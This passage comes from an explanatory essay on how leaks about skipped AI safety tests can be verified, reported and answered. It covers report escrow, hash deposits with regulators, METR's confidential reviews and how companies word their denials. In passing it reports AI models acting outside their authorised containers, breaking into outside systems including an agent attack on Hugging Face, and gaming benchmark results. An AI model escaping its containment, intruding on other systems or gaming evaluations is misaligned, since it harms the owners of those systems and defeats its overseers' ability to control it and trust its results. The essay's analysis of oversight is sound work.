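Suppose the only people who know about the missing test are the five members of Larkfield's release team. If all five would consider reporting it, and Ayres and Unkovic's guesses apply to them, escrow raises the chance of an investigation from 41% to 50%. But Osei announced the decision and perhaps Lind agreed with it, so there may be only three potential reporters. In that case, escrow raises the chance from 27% to 31%, and a sealed report has a 74% chance of never being matched.

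Requiring three matching reports would protect each reporter better, but all three people would then have to deposit a report. If each has a 14% chance of doing so, that happens about once in 360 cases.

A match can also put each reporter under more suspicion. If Larkfield learns that two of the five reported the test, each member has a 40% chance of being a source, up from 20% after a single report. The two can at least support each other, and Larkfield would find it harder to dismiss both as cranks.

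Osei could also abuse the system by depositing a fake complaint about the missing test. If a lawyer then called to say it had matched, Osei would know somebody else had reported. Checking that every depositor works at Larkfield wouldn't prevent this.

Colleagues are not fully independent sources either. If the tester and Brandt both report that the head of research approved skipping the test, the regulator still has only one source for the approval, because the tester heard about it from Brandt.

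Time is the biggest problem if the model ships on Friday. Ayres and Unkovic would let people who have deposited a report still complain on their own. An escrow could also let the tester set a deadline, so the report goes to the Attorney General on Thursday whether or not anyone else has come forward. Without a deadline, the report could easily stay sealed until long after the release. Nebraska let people in lawsuits deposit secret settlement offers that took effect only if the two sides' offers overlapped. They made 252 offers and settled one case.

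Escrow suits a problem that dozens of people have seen, such as a company-wide habit of shortening tests. When only five people know a fact, it is usually better to report it confidentially to someone who can demand the release records.

### What regulators can already demand

Existing law gives regulators parts of the first two designs. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The same office receives large developers' summaries of risk from internal use. If a developer redacts a safety document it must publish, it has to keep the complete version for five years. This rule covers published frameworks and model reports, but not the internal checklist the tester saw. New York's RAISE Act will generally give developers 72 hours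 to report an incident.

The EU comes closest to collecting full documents. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can demand. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on sale. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. Those that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice give the AI Office a report on the risks of each of these models. If a developer breaks the rules or gives misleading answers, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

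The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no specific law on AI safety, but it can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

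If Larkfield had told customers that it runs a biology test on every model, the FTC could treat the missing test as a possible deception and subpoena the release records. But the FTC would receive them only after the event, when they could already have been altered. If Larkfield had deposited hashes of the records in May, the FTC could check in October that the checklist it received was the one from May.

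None of these laws requires companies to deposit every internal test result, and summaries leave out most of what a tester knows. A regulator can't use a two-page summary of Larkfield's risks to authenticate a leaked checklist.

### What METR learned from confidential access

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a fuller document can add to a public one. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its models and gave METR a fuller version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

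Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led readers of the full version to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If an anonymous employee had made the same claim in September, a reader with only the public report would have had reason to doubt it. Someone with the full version could have supported the claim without seeing any leaked document.

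Three METR researchers based this light review only on Anthropic's internal report, which they could not check against the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions.

*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic let METR's researchers use its internal systems much as employees do. This greater access came with more secrecy. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

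The public and private versions of the August report also differed in emphasis. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was probably true, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

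### What the companies told Congress

METR had access because Anthropic agreed to it. Members of Congress who asked for records without a subpoena got much less. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models breaking into outside systems. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar acknowledged that both companies had sent some information, though not the logs, and said Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions.

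One unanswered question was how often in the past year an Anthropic model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, the closed-off part of a computer system where it was supposed to stay. Another was whether Anthropic had told any government body. An insider may have known the answer to either. If an insider had leaked a figure, Congress would have had no official number to compare it with.

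The companies' statements could also change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, including that it wrote to Congress blaming the incidents on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled this better.

OpenAI was more open about the Hugging Face attack than about the logs. It published a 37-page account and gave METR and Redwood Research, another research group, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The two groups used these to write a 91-page analysis. METR praised this as an excellent precedent. But Forlini points out that OpenAI asked the groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the activities that led to the attack began in May. OpenAI also left out the instructions it had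 given the agents. Outside reviewers who work by invitation can study only what the company chooses to show them, but a regulator with legal powers could have asked for the instructions and the records from the earlier weeks.

### Breach, capture, cost and trade secrets

The strongest argument against depositing full documents is that somebody might steal them. Larkfield's safety reports could describe how its model breaks into computers or which biology questions it answers well. If a regulator collected such reports from every frontier developer, a thief could take them all at once. Baker and colleagues warn that checking compliance can compromise sensitive information and concentrate power, and they suggest technologies that protect confidentiality. If each report is hashed with random data added, a stolen list of hashes reveals little beyond how many reports Larkfield wrote each day.

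Hashes also largely avoid the argument about trade secrets. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's October assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, though outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary. A company has a much weaker objection to depositing a hash, because a competitor can't use it to learn the method behind a result. Trade secrets become an issue only when the regulator opens a case and demands the original.

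Hashing costs almost nothing. Storing 1,024 hashes a day, at 32 bytes each, would take about 12 megabytes a year. Proving that one transcript was among Anthropic's 481 million would take only 29 hashes. Deciding what counts as a safety report, protecting the random numbers and paying people to investigate tips would cost far more.

Capture, where an overseer comes to serve the company it oversees, is harder to prevent. Amodei has proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff and isn't independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties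 would have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against capture, since the company could have vetoed the October review and did not. But the veto also weakens this evidence, because the public would see only the reviews that a company had allowed. A regulator with a legal right to the documents wouldn't need the company's permission, but its officials might still hope for a job at Larkfield or rely on Larkfield's engineers to explain the results.

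Hashes leave a captured official less room to help the company. Checking whether a file matches a deposit takes only a calculation, and if the daily roots are public, a court or another agency can repeat it. The official could still decline to ask Larkfield for the checklist. A rule letting either of two separate offices demand it, such as the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services, would make it harder for one official to shield the company this way, but it would also give more people the chance to leak the checklist.

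## Testing a company's denial

Larkfield's reply to a reporter may sound like a denial without being one. Suppose the leaked evaluation lists 26 exercises solved by version 5 on the hacking test, above the company's safety limit of 20. A spokesperson answers, "This is not an official Larkfield publication, and we take safety extremely seriously." Both statements could be true even if the evaluation is genuine and the score is right.

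### Which replies deny the fact

| Type of reply | How Larkfield might put it | Does it deny that version 5 went over the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim is false | "No run of version 5 solved more than 20 exercises." | Yes |
| The document is forged | "Nobody at Larkfield wrote this." | No, only that the document is genuine |
| It is altered, outdated or a draft | "This is an early draft with errors." | Only if Larkfield says the score is one of the errors |
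| The reporter has misread it | "That run used a longer time limit." | No, only that the score means what the reporter thinks |
| No comment on authenticity | "We don't discuss alleged leaks." | No |
| The source broke the rules | "Someone took confidential material." | No |
| The warning is hype | "This is alarmism." | No |

Larkfield could truthfully call the evaluation forged and still have exceeded its own limit, just as the frightened tester's memo was fake but its claim was true. The reporter should therefore also ask about the score.

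"Altered" and "draft" are vague words. If the source retyped the file to remove hidden marks, Larkfield can honestly say that someone altered it. An evaluation may also remain a draft until a manager approves it, even if nobody changes a figure after the draft is written.

A company's reply that the reporter misread the document deserves more attention, because it is often specific and sometimes right. A longer time limit could explain why the internal score was higher than the published one, but if Larkfield gives that explanation, it concedes that the run took place.

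If a company accuses someone of taking confidential material, that suggests the material is real, because a forged document wouldn't be the company's to keep confidential. This is weak evidence, since the spokesperson may be speaking loosely or the accusation may refer to other files the source took.

### How AI companies have replied

In April 2025 an anonymous post, supposedly by a Meta employee who had asked to resign in protest, accused the company of cheating on benchmarks for its Llama 4 models. Meta's leaders had suggested mixing the benchmarks' test sets into the later stages of training, according to the post as quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, specifically denied that Meta had trained on test sets,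 calling the claims "simply not true".

But the denial covered only one way of cheating. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Al-Dahle and LeCun could both be right, because a team can pick the best model for each test without training any of them on the test questions. A reader who took the denial to mean the published scores were fair would still have been misled.

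Companies also replied in other ways in the same two years. Meta confirmed its chatbot manual was authentic but told Reuters the offending passages were mistakes, and removed them. OpenAI dismissed three researchers and accused them of mishandling information. When the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had put the schedule ahead of employees' warnings, the company gave a general assurance about its commitment to safety. But it flatly denied the rumour that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

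None of these replies called a leaked document forged. Criticising the source or giving a vague assurance is safer than falsely claiming forgery, which any employee who has seen the original can contradict. But a handful of publicised cases can't show that companies claim forgery less often than they attack the source, and companies may claim forgery more often as forgeries become more common.

### Dismissing a warning as hype

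The clearest accusations of hype in 2026 came from politicians and commentators reacting to public warnings and disclosures. On 5 October Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to complain of his "alarmist approach". Stan (2026), in *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, reports that Moreno cited Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest in a product that it said might lead to their extinction. That is a fair question about the company's consistency, but the answer wouldn't show whether Hubinger's estimate is too high.

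Others suspect that companies exaggerate danger to impress investors. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) accused the company of scare tactics. It quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who thinks investors hear a warning about danger as a boast about power. In 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and the company later received $1 billion from Microsoft. When Meta announced in August that one of its models had breached another company's systems, it didn't name the company or say how long the breach had lasted. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta* (Bordoloi, 2026), a tongue-in-cheek column, treats the announcement as a bid for attention.

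The suspicion of hype is reasonable when a company publishes a vague and frightening story. It is less reasonable when someone leaks that the company skipped a test, because that makes the company look careless rather than powerful. A leak about a frighteningly capable model warrants more suspicion, since an employee who owns shares might profit from the excitement.

An accusation of hype concerns a company's motive, but records can settle whether the event happened. Hugging Face's chief executive supported OpenAI's account of the July attack within days. The transcripts that METR and Redwood Research later studied are much better evidence of whether the attack happened than guesses about why OpenAI published the story.

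### Questions that are hard to dodge

A reporter who gets a vague reply from Larkfield can follow up with narrower questions:

- Did any run of version 5 solve more than 20 exercises before release?
- Does a document with this title and date exist on Larkfield's systems, in any version?
- Which sentence in it is false?
- Who checked, and which records did they look at?
- Will Larkfield show the original to an outside reviewer?

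The question about the score is the safest for the source. Most of the other questions would reveal that a document has leaked, so the reporter should agree on them with the source beforehand.

When a company says a document is "full of errors", it helps to ask which sentence is false. If Larkfield can point only to a misspelled name, readers can draw their own conclusions about the score. If it says the score was 16, the reporter has a specific claim to check with the former tester.

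By asking who checked, a reporter can learn whether the spokesperson rang one manager or had someone search the test records. An outside reviewer could do that search under a confidentiality agreement, but would need a way to tell whether Larkfield had rewritten the records, such as a hash deposited with a regulator.

If Larkfield refuses to answer any of the five questions, the reporter can print the question and the refusal, for example: "Larkfield did not say whether any test run had exceeded its limit." That is fairer than calling the company's general assurance a denial.

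### Tesla's deepfake argument

If a company claims forgery, the natural next question is what evidence it has. Judges have had to decide how much to demand.

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California with its Autopilot system on. His family sued, and wanted to use recordings in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the system's safety. Boing Boing's *Judge deeply troubled by Tesla's claim Elon isn't liable for things he* (2023) quotes Tesla's response that it could neither admit nor deny that the recordings were authentic, because Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes.

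Tesla refused to say whether the recordings were authentic, but it never claimed they were fake. Deepfakes were a weak excuse for refusing, because Tesla could have asked Musk whether he had said the words.

Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling". She wrote in her ruling, as quoted by Daily Dot, that it would mean famous people "can simply say whatever they like in the public domain" and then avoid responsibility for it. Nayak and O'Kane (2023) report in *Elon Musk's lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety could* that she moved to have Musk testify about the recordings. Tesla settled the case in April 2024, before trial.

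A reporter can't order anyone to testify but can copy the judge's approach. If the evaluation names Osei as its author, the reporter can ask Larkfield whether anyone has asked Osei about it.

Courts have also rejected vague claims of forgery in criminal cases. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case about a video of a sexual assault. Police never found the device that recorded it, but the victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. On 9 October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court held that speculation wasn't enough to keep the video out.

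According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the Council similarly advises judges not to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without examining it.

### The proposed US evidence rules

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, someone who offers a document in court needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it is genuine. A witness who recognises the document will usually do. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a working draft of an addition, Rule 901(c), for items that one side says AI fabricated:

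1. The side that claims fabrication must present enough evidence to support a finding of it.
2. If it does, the side offering the item must show the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

The draft is not in force, and on 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish it for comment, according to Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, writes that courts have seen few disputes over deepfakes and that the committee wants a text ready in case they become common. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, 15 of 931 federal judges said a litigant had challenged evidence in their court as a deepfake.

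The committee also held back Rule 707, a separate proposal on evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as the output of a face-recognition program. When no expert presents the output, the rule would generally hold it to the reliability standards for expert testimony. The committee discussed deepfakes again at a meeting in Boston on 15 October. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI.

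Suppose a dismissed tester sues Larkfield and offers 200 chat messages as evidence, and an expert charges $500 to authenticate each one. If Larkfield could shift the burden to the tester just by calling the messages deepfakes, the tester would have to pay $100,000. Under the draft's first step, Larkfield would have to produce evidence of fabrication before the burden shifted. If a message is fake, Larkfield can often do this cheaply by showing that its own server has no such message.

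This step could still make genuine leaks harder to authenticate. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists facts that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested could support a claim of fabrication: missing metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held it, and known use of AI tools by the person offering it. An honest tester who photographed a screen, removed the metadata and used a chatbot to disguise their prose might match all four. Under the draft, a witness's testimony that they recognised the document would then ordinarily not be enough. A tester who sues can at least demand the original from Larkfield, but a journalist can't.

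The draft also doesn't help with a fake that nobody challenges. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recording led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and the informant was sentenced for obstruction. Nobody has established whether AI made the recording. The survey of judges couldn't include fakes that escaped notice, so its figure of 15 is a poor guide to how many reach court.

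Judges can also stop lawyers from telling a jury that nothing is trustworthy any more. Furman cites a 2021 New York case in which a judge overturned the result because the defence lawyer had claimed, without basis, that the other side's videos were "manufactured". A reporter can apply the same standard by asking Larkfield for evidence of forgery and reporting whether it gave any.

### How much a denial should count

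Suppose the reporter is 68% confident that version 5 exceeded the limit, as in the earlier example of a memo that passed one check when forgery was common. Larkfield then issues a specific denial. If Larkfield issues such denials for 95% of false claims and 90% of true ones, how much should the reporter's confidence fall?

Among 1,000 claims like this one, 680 would be true and 320 false. Larkfield would deny 612 of the true claims and 304 of the false ones, so 612 of the 916 denied claims would be true. The denial lowers the reporter's belief only from 68% to 67%.

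If penalties for lying reduced the share of true claims that Larkfield denies to 20%, it would deny only 136 true claims, along with the same 304 false ones, so a denial would lower belief in a claim to 31%. It would leave 544 true claims and only 16 false ones undenied, so the absence of a denial would be even stronger evidence than before, raising belief to 97%.

| | Larkfield denies 90% of true claims | Larkfield denies 20% of true claims |
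| --- | --- | --- |
| After a specific denial | 67% | 31% |
| After no specific denial | 81% | 97% |

An honest company should therefore want penalties for false denials, because they would make its own denials much more convincing. The statement "We take safety extremely seriously" belongs in the bottom row of the table.

### Penalties for a false denial

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. If Larkfield is a large developer and falsely said that version 5 had stayed under the limit in its framework, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

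A false claim that the evaluation was forged might be harder to punish, because Larkfield could argue that it had spoken only about a document. This is another reason to ask about the score. The law also excuses a company's statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so a spokesperson who relied on a careful search of the records would have a better excuse than one who guessed.

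From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties for false statements by large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU AI Act's fines for misleading information apply to what a developer tells the authorities, so a false statement to a newspaper wouldn't be enough on its own for a fine.

The state penalties are probably too small to cut false denials from 90% to 20%. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

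A false denial could cost a listed company, such as Meta or Anthropic, far more under securities law. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 bars a company from knowingly or recklessly misleading investors about a fact that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued a manufacturer that had publicly denied merger talks three times while holding them, because they had sold their shares too early. The US Supreme Court held that the denials could be unlawful if the talks were important enough. Investors could bring a similar case over a false denial about a safety test, but they would have to show that the test mattered to them as investors.

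Vague statements carry much less legal risk, because courts often treat general optimism as too imprecise to mislead anyone. Stronger penalties for lying might therefore persuade a company with something to hide to say "no comment" or offer a vague assurance instead.

### When the company is innocent

A company also has honest reasons to say nothing. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that if a company truthfully denied false rumours and answered true ones with "no comment", investors would learn to read "no comment" as confirmation. A company can avoid this by refusing to discuss any leak. Its silence is then equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the reporter's belief should stay at 68%.

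A wrongly accused company may also be unable to prove that something didn't happen without exposing secrets. To show that no run of version 5 went over the limit, Larkfield would have to open the records of every run. Those records might show how the model breaks into computers, which would interest criminals as well as competitors. Even explaining how it spotted the forgery would help future forgers, who would learn, for example, to use eight-digit run numbers like Larkfield's real ones.

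Suppose these worries lead Larkfield to deny only 60% of false claims, while penalties keep its denials of true claims at 20%. If Larkfield doesn't deny a claim, the probability that the claim is true then rises to 81%, rather than 97%. A reporter should treat silence as strong evidence only when the company normally answers questions of this kind.

An outside reviewer could help an innocent company by searching the test records under a confidentiality agreement and saying publicly only whether any run of version 5 had solved more than 20 exercises. For this to be convincing, the reviewer would have to choose which records to search, and Larkfield would have to give up any right to veto the answer. But arranging such a review could take weeks, so a company that declines one the day before publication may not have had time.
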